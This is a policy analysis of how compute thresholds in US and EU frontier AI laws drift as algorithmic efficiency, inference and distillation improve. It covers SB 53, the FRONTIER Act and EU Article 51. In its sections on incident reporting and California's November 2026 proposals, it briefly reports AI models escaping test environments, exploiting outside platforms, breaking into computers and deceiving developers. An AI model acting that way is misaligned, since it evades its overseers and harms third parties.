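Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. The public evidence also shows that a government might learn of an acceleration late. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the released models alone could suggest a single jump in ability with no lasting change of pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included, and regulators normally do not see those. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that even the released models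 are becoming harder to assess.

### How much less compute the same ability needs

The rate that matters most for a compute threshold is the growth of algorithmic efficiency. Let g be the factor by which the training compute needed for a given ability falls each year. If g is 3, a model that matches last year's best needs a third of the compute. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of g from 3 to 60.

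The low-end estimates agree fairly well. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three sources in which the compute or cost needed for a given performance halves every 8, 6 and 7½ months, giving g of about 2.8, 4 and 3. The last estimate comes from *The Price of Progress*, which used the prices of models that anyone may download and host, because competition leaves little profit in them, and then removed the effect of falling hardware prices.

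*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate. Its author is less confident than the title suggests, and expects about 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. Catch-up progress is the reduction in compute needed to match a level that another developer has already reached. The first developer to reach a level is usually in a hurry and doesn't know the most efficient way to get there. Later developers know that it is possible, and often roughly how. The most efficient of them may therefore need far less compute than the first, even if methods at the leading companies improve steadily.

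Catch-up is arguably the right measure for a compute threshold. A lawmaker who chose 10^26 FLOP because of what models trained with that much compute could do wants to know when somebody can build an equally capable model with less compute.

The data are also sparse, because few developers publish how much compute they used and few models match an earlier one closely enough to compare. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports direct comparisons that gave yearly rates from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10, but describes the method as quite unreliable. Much of the unreliability comes from converting differences over short intervals into yearly rates. If a model needs a fifth of the compute of one released a month earlier, the yearly rate is 5^12, or about 244 million.

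Another difficulty is that g depends on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by researchers at the MIT FutureTech group, tested innovations one at a time and found that most saved little compute, while a few saved a lot and helped more at larger scales. At the scale of 2023 training runs, 72% of the measured gain (on a logarithmic scale) came from a single change, the move from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, which most current language models use. An earlier study put the total gain over a decade at 22,000-fold, or about 2.7-fold a year. For a tiny training run of 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the same decade may have been only 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware.

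Researchers do not fully agree on the causes either. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of what people call algorithmic progress may really be better training data. It adds that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by almost a factor of ten. For example, the companies with the best methods may also have the most compute, so a statistical model could attribute to compute gains that came from the methods, and underestimate g.

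A value of about 3 is therefore cautious, and 10 is plausible. A value of 60 may describe how quickly followers caught up with certain models over a short period.

A compute limit would do little to slow this progress. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute each took to develop. About half would still have been possible if each researcher had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model. A quarter needed almost no operations because they were more efficient ways of doing the same mathematics. The estimates leave out failed experiments, so they understate the compute researchers used, though researchers under a limit would presumably waste less.

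### The arithmetic of drift

If efficiency improves g-fold a year, an ability that once needed C operations needs fewer after t years:

C(t) = C / g^t

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, it falls tenfold in 12 / log₁₀(g) months. At g = 3, it falls 27-fold in three years, so a capability that once took 10^26 FLOP then takes about 3.7 × 10^24.

| Yearly efficiency gain (g) | Compute needed after three years for what once took 10^26 FLOP | Time to a tenfold drift |
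|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| 10 | 10^23 | 12 months |
| 60 | about 5 × 10^20 | 7 months |

The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP was ten times the European one. Even at the slowest rate in the table, after about two years a model with the abilities that once required 10^26 FLOP could be trained with less compute than the European threshold. After three years, its final training run would cost about $2.6 million instead of $70 million at the 2024 prices Heim and Koessler used, and less if chip prices fell.

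By Cochran and Paine's figures, the IAEA's plutonium threshold was eight times too high half a century after the first bomb. A compute threshold that was exactly right when adopted would be eight times too high after 23 months at g = 3, and after 11 months at g = 10. To keep the error below a factor of two, a regulator would have to revise it every seven or eight months at g = 3, and every three or four at g = 10.

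The bottom row of the table shows why extrapolation is risky. A single Nvidia A100 chip, running at full speed, performs 5 × 10^20 operations in less than three weeks. At g = 60, anyone with one such chip could therefore reproduce the abilities of a $70 million model three years later.

A rate of 60 may hold for some months, but there are good reasons to doubt that it can be compounded over three years. The high estimates describe the period soon after a level is first reached, when the easy savings are still available, and those savings can be made only once. Roodman and Bye's data show this slowdown for prices, though not for training compute. If the MIT researchers are right, the savings also shrink as training runs get smaller, so each further reduction is harder than the last.

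But g may also rise. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, works out what METR's finding would mean for efficiency. She treats overall progress as the product of training compute and how efficiently developers use it. She estimates that if overall progress doubled in speed while training compute grew no faster than before, efficiency would have to grow two to three times as fast.

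Doubling the pace of growth squares the yearly gain, so a company that used to triple its efficiency each year would now improve it 9-fold. At three times the pace, the gain would be 27-fold. The time to a tenfold drift would fall from 25 months to about 13 at double the pace and about 8 at triple. This is a rough calculation about one company, and the rest of the industry may drift more slowly because Anthropic has reason to keep its methods from competitors. Even so, a regulator cannot safely measure g once and write a fixed schedule of reductions into law.

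### More models cross the line

Growth in training runs has the opposite effect, pushing more of them over a fixed threshold. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the EU's threshold is static while the compute behind the largest models has doubled about every six months. At that pace, a developer whose training runs are a tenth of the threshold will cross it in about 20 months.

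Developers further behind can follow because compute is becoming cheaper and more plentiful. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the AI computing capacity installed each quarter doubles every nine months. Barnett estimates that computing performance per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year. If that continued, a training run at the EU threshold that cost $7 million in 2024 would cost about $3.2 million in 2027. A high threshold therefore protects small firms less each year.

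Suppose a law sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP when only the largest companies train at that scale. If the largest runs keep doubling every six months, they will use 64 times as much compute three years later. The law would then cover a software firm's model trained on hospital records with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 2% of what the leaders use, even though the model does little except summarise patient histories. The law would not cover another firm's model for finding flaws in software, trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, even if better methods made it as capable as the models that originally worried the legislature.

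The threshold now covers some models it shouldn't and misses some it should cover, and no other number would fix both problems. Raising it to 10^27 would exempt the hospital firm but leave the second model even further below the threshold. If it were lowered to 10^24, it would cover the second model, but also many harmless ones.

Whether lawmakers should raise or lower the threshold over time depends on what the law is for, so the two drifts do not simply cancel out. A general-purpose model trained with 10^26 FLOP in the third year is more capable than one trained with the same compute in the first, so it is not safe just because such models have become common. If lawmakers fear a certain level of ability, they should keep lowering the threshold unless experience shows that models at that level do little harm. If they mainly want to watch the few companies at the frontier, where new abilities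 appear first, they should keep raising it. Erben and colleagues, whose work Ansari cites, recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it periodically. That makes sense for watching the frontier but would do nothing to address the risk from models at the feared level of ability.

### Ability that training compute does not capture

The arithmetic so far rests on the assumptions that ability comes from training and that somebody can add up the relevant operations. Both assumptions have weakened since the first thresholds were written, partly because of reinforcement learning. In this stage, which follows pre-training, a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics or code, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

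The operations used in reinforcement learning can count towards a model's total training compute, but they may not add as much ability per operation as pre-training, or the same kind. Much of the benefit seems to come from training the model to use a longer chain of reasoning well. Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ greatly in ability, depending on how their developers divided it between the two stages, and some of the difference appears only when the models are allowed to reason at length.

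Inference compute weakens the link further. A simple example is repeated attempts. Suppose a model solves a certain problem 2% of the time, each attempt is independent, and a program can tell when an answer is right. The chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is:

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87

The user has turned a model that nearly always fails into one that usually succeeds, without changing the model or adding to its training compute. This works well for finding software flaws, because an attacker can test whether an attack succeeds, but badly for questions whose right answers are hard to recognise.

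Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, gives a hypothetical case in which an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once needs only 10^24 in one that samples many answers or reasons for longer. He also stresses scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes and work through a task in many steps. Companies other than the developer often write this software after the model's release. A law that classifies a model once, at the end of training, will miss such changes. None of the threshold schemes he reviews attaches a duty to inference.

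This loophole has a limit. Barnett notes that a dangerous ability that requires a lot of inference may be feasible only in large data centres, which governments could monitor anyway. But the supply of inference is growing fast. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Distillation makes the count itself ambiguous. Suppose a developer spends 10^26 FLOP on a large model, has it write ten billion tokens (pieces of words) of worked answers, and uses these to help train a smaller model at a cost of 10^23 FLOP. A standard rule of thumb is that generating a token takes about two operations for every parameter in use. If the large model uses 100 billion parameters, the worked answers cost:

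2 × 10^11 FLOP per token × 10^10 tokens = 2 × 10^21 FLOP

Adding the compute used to generate the larger model's answers raises the smaller model's total by only 2%, leaving it at about a hundredth of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so this method is under-inclusive. Adding the larger model's training compute as well would push the total above 10^26 FLOP, but that method is over-inclusive because it would catch every modest program trained on a large model's answers. It would also require the smaller model's developer to know how much compute went into the larger one, which may belong to a competitor that keeps the figure secret.

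No good public measurement shows how much of recent progress in small models comes from distillation, but researchers can observe how soon small or freely available models match the leaders. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. In cybersecurity, the best model with downloadable weights performs about as well as the leading closed models of six to seven months earlier, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Better algorithms and data also explain part of how quickly these models catch up. An ability that required one of the world's largest training runs can reach a home computer before many legislatures have finished amending a statute.

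### The dispute of 2024

Critics were already raising several of these problems when the first thresholds were new. Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab Cohere For AI, called thresholds shortsighted in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). As Ansari summarises her argument, the relationship between training compute and risk is not stable, and more compute does not always bring more risk. She also objected that thresholds do not account for how people improve a model after training.

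Heim and Koessler defended thresholds in the same year but accepted much of this, so they proposed compute only as a first filter. Hooker's criticism is therefore stronger against a law that treats compute as a measure of danger and attaches duties directly to it than against one that uses compute only to decide which models to test.

The later evidence favours Hooker on the facts. Reasoning models arrived within months of her paper, and they rely on inference in a way she had said thresholds ignored. Ansari now calls the idea that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier". That is probably right if "determines" means that nothing else matters, but training compute still matters a lot. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI. Part of that money pays for running models, but companies would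 hardly spend it if larger training runs had stopped producing better ones.

On policy, most writers have moved towards Heim and Koessler's position. Ansari finds broad agreement that thresholds remain useful as a first filter but are not enough on their own. Barnett wants governments to keep the option of banning dangerous training runs and would base the ban on a compute threshold, but he adds that states would also have to restrict research into more efficient algorithms. Otherwise they would have to keep lowering the threshold, and a single consumer chip might eventually be enough to train a dangerous model.

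The drift calculation exposes a weakness in the defence of thresholds as a filter. A filter that catches too many models is tolerable, because later tests will clear the harmless ones, at some cost to their developers. Missing dangerous models is the more serious error, because nobody is then obliged to test them. The growth of training runs mostly causes the first kind of error, while better algorithms, longer inference and distillation all cause the second. Heim and Koessler expected the filter to lose accuracy slowly enough for lawmakers to adjust it. At g = 3, a legislature that acted every year or two might just about manage. At g = 10, or at the pace Cotra infers for Anthropic, the filter would be wrong by a factor of ten in about a year and would miss the models that most needed testing.

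## How have compute thresholds fared in American frontier AI laws?

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 brought the 10^26 FLOP threshold into American policy, and lawmakers have copied it since. California's legislature used it in a bill that the governor vetoed and then in a law. New York and Illinois also put it in laws, and members of Congress put it in a federal bill. The number stayed the same over those three years, but the power to revise it shrank. The executive order required an official to keep it up to date. California's law only calls for recommendations, and the federal bill as introduced would let an official raise the threshold but not lower it.

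### The executive order and SB 1047

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required companies to tell the federal government about training runs that used more than 10^26 operations. They had to report how they protected the resulting models from theft and how the models performed in safety tests. No publicly known model had used that much compute, so at first the threshold covered only future models. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to define which models companies must report and to update the definition regularly, and the 10^26 threshold applied only until the secretary first defined them. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the provisional threshold was a thousand times lower.

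No later American threshold has been as easy to change, at least on paper, because the secretary of commerce could do so without a vote in Congress or even a new executive order. In practice, the Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule in September 2024 that kept the threshold at 10^26. The rule was still unfinished when President Trump revoked President Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which ended the secretary's power to update the threshold.

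California's legislature passed a stricter bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, in August 2024. It would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training, keep the ability to shut the model down, and submit to outside audits. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency could have changed the compute threshold, and the original would have stayed in force until it did.

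The agency's power was weaker than it looks, because it could change the compute threshold but not the $100 million minimum cost, which would rise with inflation. At the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used, a training run of 10^26 FLOP cost about $70 million, already below that minimum, and one of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million. Real costs may have been several times higher. Even so, lowering the threshold to 10^25 would have covered few additional models, because the cost test would still have exempted most of them. As computing became cheaper, $100 million would also have bought a larger training run each year.

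Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He wrote that "any framework for effectively regulating AI needs to keep pace with the technology itself" (quoted in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). He also objected that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered. He then asked a group of experts for advice, which they gave in the report by Bommasani and colleagues.

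### How SB 53 lost its updating power

State senator Scott Wiener, who had sponsored SB 1047, followed it with SB 53, a narrower bill that relied on transparency. Large developers would have to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, but the state would not set a standard for them to meet.

In the draft of 8 July 2025, the 10^26 threshold was temporary. According to the committee's analysis for a hearing that month, the draft would have let the state's Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation, by 1 January 2027 and then every year. The Attorney General would have had to consider whether a company could tell before training that the law would cover it, how complicated the test was, and whether outsiders could verify the answer. These are the usual reasons for measuring compute, so an Attorney General might well have kept a compute threshold and changed only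 the number, though the draft didn't require that.

The draft also limited the power by requiring any new definition to apply to well-resourced developers at the frontier. If the Attorney General concluded that a smaller company, or one well behind the frontier, could create substantial catastrophic risk, they had to report this to the Legislature with a proposal, and only new legislation could extend the law to such companies. The Attorney General could therefore have used the power to cover a rich frontier company that learned to train leading models with less compute than the threshold, but not a small firm with a dangerous model.

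For a hearing on 11 September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the ways in which the bill had become narrower "to address opposition concerns". By 5 September, a new draft had removed the Attorney General's power, dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, and raised a revenue test, which the committee had proposed in July, from $100 million to $500 million. Anthropic supported the bill. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it, and three others, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless the Legislature amended it further.

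Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. In place of the Attorney General's power, the law requires a yearly review by the state's Department of Technology, with the first due by 1 January 2027. The department must assess recent developments and send the Legislature nonbinding recommendations on how the law should define frontier models and the developers it covers.

Correcting the threshold through a recommendation would normally take a year longer than correcting it by regulation. Suppose the threshold was exactly right on the day Newsom signed, and algorithmic efficiency triples each year, which is a cautious estimate. A regulation in force on 1 January 2027 would correct a fourfold error. A recommendation delivered on the same day would still have to become a bill, and a bill that passes in 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, when the error would be almost twelvefold.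 The Legislature can act sooner, but only with two-thirds of both houses. If efficiency instead grows tenfold a year, the errors are about 18-fold and 178-fold, and neither procedure is good enough.

The September draft made a second change, which probably mattered more. Under the July draft, one training run above 10^26 would have made a company a large developer, with duties covering its other foundation models (broadly trained models that people can adapt to many tasks) as well. The company could have left a model out of its safety protocol if it explained why the model posed no material catastrophic risk. It would have had to report serious incidents involving any of its foundation models. Under the September draft, the duties covered only the individual models above the threshold. The law encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents involving their smaller models.

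An outdated threshold would have mattered much less under the July approach. A company that trained one very large model and nine efficient ones would have had duties for all ten, but under the final law it has duties only for the very large one. The second change therefore made updating the threshold far more urgent, even though only the first change concerned updating.

### New York, Illinois and Congress

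New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after negotiating amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the Washington think tank AEI, finds that all three state laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Morrison Foerster's "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits, which start in 2028. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect at the start of 2027, and both set the compute threshold of 10^26 operations in the statute itself.

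The version of the RAISE Act that passed in June 2025 also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $5 million paid for about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. A distilled model trained with 10^23 FLOP would have cost about $70,000, far below the minimum. The clause addressed a real gap but would have covered only the most expensive distilled models.

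In July 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, brought the threshold to Congress by introducing the FRONTIER Act with five cosponsors from both parties. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes one of them, Scott Franklin, as wanting to focus on "the handful of companies" that develop the most advanced models. The bill has three tiers. Any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP must publish reports on its models and notify the government of serious incidents. Companies with large revenues and AI spending must also publish a safety framework and undergo audits. The largest companies must hire a licensed outside body to assess them continuously.

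Under the July text of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the sponsors revised in November, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security "may by regulation increase" the compute threshold but has no power to lower it. Yet the next paragraph requires the official to choose the level that best separates dangerous models from harmless ones, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are the main reason to lower a threshold. An Under Secretary who concluded that 10^26 was ten times too high would be unable to reduce it.

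A power only to raise thresholds assures companies that an official cannot extend federal regulation to them without a vote in Congress. It also lets the government release firms from duties when large training runs become ordinary. But it can correct only thresholds that cover too many firms, and it is slow. The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least once every two years, and a new one takes effect no sooner than 180 days after final publication.

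The threshold would matter even more in an emergency. According to the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Since frontier models are defined as those above 10^26 FLOP, the secretary could not use this power against a smaller model, however dangerous. A compute threshold makes some sense as a way to spare small models from paperwork, but much less as a limit on what officials can do once they have found that a catastrophe is imminent.

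The summary also says the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, and names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. If Congress had passed the July text, California probably could not have lowered its own threshold to make up for the federal one.

| Text | Date | Threshold | Who could change the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023, revoked January 2025 | 10^26 (10^23 for biological data) | Secretary of Commerce |
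| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed September 2024 | 10^26 and $100 million | Government Operations Agency, from 2027, but only the compute figure |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Superseded | 10^26 | Attorney General, by 2027 and then yearly |
| SB 53 as signed | September 2025 | 10^26 | Legislature, after yearly recommendations |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Signed December 2025 | 10^26 | Legislature |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Signed July 2026 | 10^26 | Legislature |
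| FRONTIER Act, July text | Introduced July 2026 | 10^26 | Under Secretary of Commerce, upwards only |

Reusing an old compute threshold loosens the rule as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency tripled each year, the compute needed for a given ability fell about 20-fold between October 2023 and July 2026. A developer could then stay just under 10^26 FLOP with a model that would have taken 2 × 10^27 FLOP using 2023 methods. Congress was therefore considering a much looser rule than Biden's, even with the same number.

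### Most Claude models fall below the threshold

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that outsiders overestimate how much compute the company uses. He said that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that some took considerably less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, also gives his explanation that much of the recent gain in ability came from better algorithms. He expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much.

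McCandlish did not give totals for individual models, so we cannot tell whether a typical Claude model fell just short of 10^26 or used a tenth of it. The difference matters for anyone choosing a new threshold. The disclosure also comes from a company that benefits from a reputation for efficiency. But McCandlish accepted that publishing the information hurt Anthropic competitively, and the claim is awkward for the company because it makes Anthropic look less regulated than people had assumed.

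The shortfall does not seem to depend on which training Anthropic counted. According to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other refinement after pre-training, which SB 53 also counts.

In the same discussion, however, Vladimir Nesov, who regularly estimates the size of training runs, guesses that the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 operations. If so, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under SB 53, but its duties apply to those models and not to most of the others. Under the July 2025 draft, one model above the same threshold would have been enough to extend them to all its other models.

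Even experienced outsiders such as Nesov have trouble checking whether a model crosses the threshold. He had estimated that training the Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, well above the threshold. He now suspects that the true figure could be about a quarter of that, which would put them below it. Lawmakers chose training compute partly because outsiders could verify it, but the public can't see the records of firms that rent out chips.

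Part of the difficulty is that operations differ in precision. A chip can multiply numbers stored in 16 bits or, less precisely, in 8 bits, and it performs the 8-bit operations faster. Nesov estimates that they are about twice as fast on older Nvidia chips and 4.4 times as fast on its new Rubin chips. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act count "integer or floating-point operations" without distinguishing between levels of precision. A company using 8-bit operations could therefore report more than four times as many operations as one using 16-bit operations, even if both ran the same number of Rubin chips at full speed for the same number of days.

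McCandlish wrote that, with a compute threshold of 10^26 alone, the rules had not covered a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

A lower threshold would not have closed that kind of gap by itself. Even for models above 10^26, SB 53 makes a loss of control reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, a condition the September draft introduced for some types of incident. If a model broke into another company's computers and injured nobody, its developer would therefore usually not have to report it, unless the damage was catastrophic or the model had deceived the developer in a way that increased catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act's July text would fix this by covering any loss of control, but it too applies only to models above 10^26.

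### Does a high threshold protect small developers?

Anthropic described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53. In June 2026 it published a policy framework that called for governments to be able to stop risky releases (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). McCandlish says that since that month the company has also recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most competitors because he thinks it trains more efficiently. Competitors that need more compute for the same ability would presumably already be above 10^26.

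In October, a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted began to circulate among lawmakers with the lower threshold of 10^25. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected that this threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He thought some of the ideas could be reasonable if the bill covered only true frontier companies.

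The objection has some merit. A venture-backed startup can afford a training run of 10^25 FLOP. Many such startups will build models that endanger nobody, and young companies have few lawyers. Sacks would be right to complain if every developer above 10^25 FLOP had the same duties as Anthropic.

But a compute threshold is not the only thing that protects a small company. SB 53 also has its revenue test, and the two work together as follows:

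| Developer's yearly revenue | Duties for a model above 10^26 FLOP | Duties for a model below 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| More than $500 million | Safety framework, full transparency report, risk summaries to the state, incident reports | None of these |
| $500 million or less | Short transparency report, incident reports | None of these |

The revenue test already keeps the expensive duties away from startups. The 10^26 threshold adds the exemption in the upper right-hand cell, where a company with billions in revenue has no duties for a powerful model because it trained the model efficiently. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 for companies above $500 million, which is roughly what McCandlish describes, would exempt fewer such models without affecting startups. Protecting small developers is therefore a weak reason to keep the 10^26 threshold for large ones.

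Even the requirements in the lower left-hand cell, which apply to smaller developers, are not very burdensome. A smaller developer's transparency report must give its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Most companies put nearly all of this on a product page. The duty to report a critical incident within 15 days is more serious, but few startups should ever have one.

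A harder problem is that sparing small developers may not always be safe. In the opening findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and need new legislation. Sparing small developers was a reasonable risk in 2025, when the most capable models were also among the most expensive. It looks less reasonable after Anthropic's disclosure, because other firms may learn the methods that let a large company train below the threshold.

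A lower threshold does not make a law strong. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged Anthropic's draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than under existing law. Congress could combine Anthropic's threshold with the FRONTIER Act's duties.

### What California proposed in November 2026

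California Governor Gavin Newsom released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* on 18 November 2026, before the Department of Technology's first review. The state's Government Operations Agency prepared the report with the state's emergency office and four outside experts. The announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), says the report came after dozens of incidents in which AI models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms.

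The report recommends that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline safety standards that all AI companies must follow. Independent bodies would test models during training and development as well as at release. Companies would report more kinds of incidents and keep verified procedures for shutting down their models. In an emergency, the state could order an immediate shutdown. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, which the announcement describes as a model designing its own successor without human input.

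Several of these proposals would fix problems that changing the compute threshold could not. Wider incident reporting could cover a break-in that injures nobody. Testing during development would give the state information about models before their public release. A cap on self-improvement would address one cause of the threshold's drift, although it would be difficult to define and enforce.

The proposal for baseline standards goes furthest, because a standard that applies to every AI company needs no compute threshold and cannot become obsolete as the 10^26 threshold has. But a firm that summarises patient records and a firm that trains the world's most capable model would both have to comply, so the standards would have to be very light or vary with the danger. If they vary, the state again needs a way to tell dangerous models from harmless ones, which is the problem that led lawmakers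 to use a threshold.

Changing SB 53's 10^26 threshold requires legislation, because the law lets neither the governor's experts nor the Department of Technology change it. If the Legislature passed a bill in 2027, the current threshold would normally stay in force until 2028.

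## Has the EU kept its rules for general-purpose models up to date?

The EU's AI Act avoids a central weakness of the American laws by letting the European Commission, the EU's executive, raise or lower the compute threshold without a new law. The Commission must do so when necessary, but the threshold has stayed at 10^25 FLOP since negotiators agreed on it in December 2023.

### A law that ChatGPT interrupted

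The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the Act sorted AI by its use. Software that ranks job applicants would carry strict duties, for example, while a spam filter would carry almost none. This left no obvious place for a model that can do both. Legislators were still negotiating when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and they added a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, regards the use of compute thresholds for these models as a significant shift from the original technology-neutral design.

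The chapter's duties applied from August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them a year later. In the meantime, the two best-known American developers kept releasing models:

| Step | Date | New from OpenAI since the previous step | New from Anthropic since the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the Act | April 2021 | (GPT-3 already available) | |
| ChatGPT appears | November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | |
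| Negotiators reach a deal | December 2023 | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 1 and 2 |
| Duties apply | August 2025 | GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1, o3 | Claude 3, 3.5, 3.7 and 4 |
| Commission can enforce them | August 2026 | GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 | Later versions of Claude 4, then Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |

The negotiators set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, about half of the 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates it took to train GPT-4, the best-known model of 2023. They did so before OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Anthropic had released no models when ChatGPT appeared, and it was on its fifth generation by the time the Commission could fine providers.

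Providers have the longest to comply for their oldest models. They have until August 2027 for any model they put on the market before August 2025, according to *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a summary from SCAI, the Sorbonne's AI centre. By then they will have withdrawn many of these models.

### How Article 51 works

The EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable ones, must also test the model, including by attacking it, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure (law firm Pinsent Masons, *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*). Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that these duties may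 extend to models that a company uses only internally.

The European Commission's *Article 51* classifies a model as carrying systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. Because this is hard to establish, the article adds a presumption that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can then argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides whether to accept this.

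The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria the Commission must consider, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. These criteria cover much that training compute doesn't measure. But the Commission has to assemble evidence for each model separately, and the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

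An obvious candidate appeared in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones. DeepSeek had built it by further training an earlier model, V3, and had published enough about V3 for anyone to estimate its training compute. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token:

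6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

V3 was trained with a third of the threshold compute, so the presumption did not apply to it, and the extra training for R1 was far too small to close the gap. Pinsent Masons thought it highly likely that the Commission would consider designating the model behind a mainstream DeepSeek app, whether or not the model met the threshold.

The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with "the most advanced models", so the definition changes as models improve, but the compute threshold for presuming that a model has those capabilities does not. A model with GPT-4's abilities no longer matches the most advanced models, but the law still presumes that it does if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. This is a reason to raise the threshold. A model that matches the most advanced models with less compute than that meets the definition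 without triggering the presumption, which is a reason to rely on the threshold less.

### The steps of a delegated act

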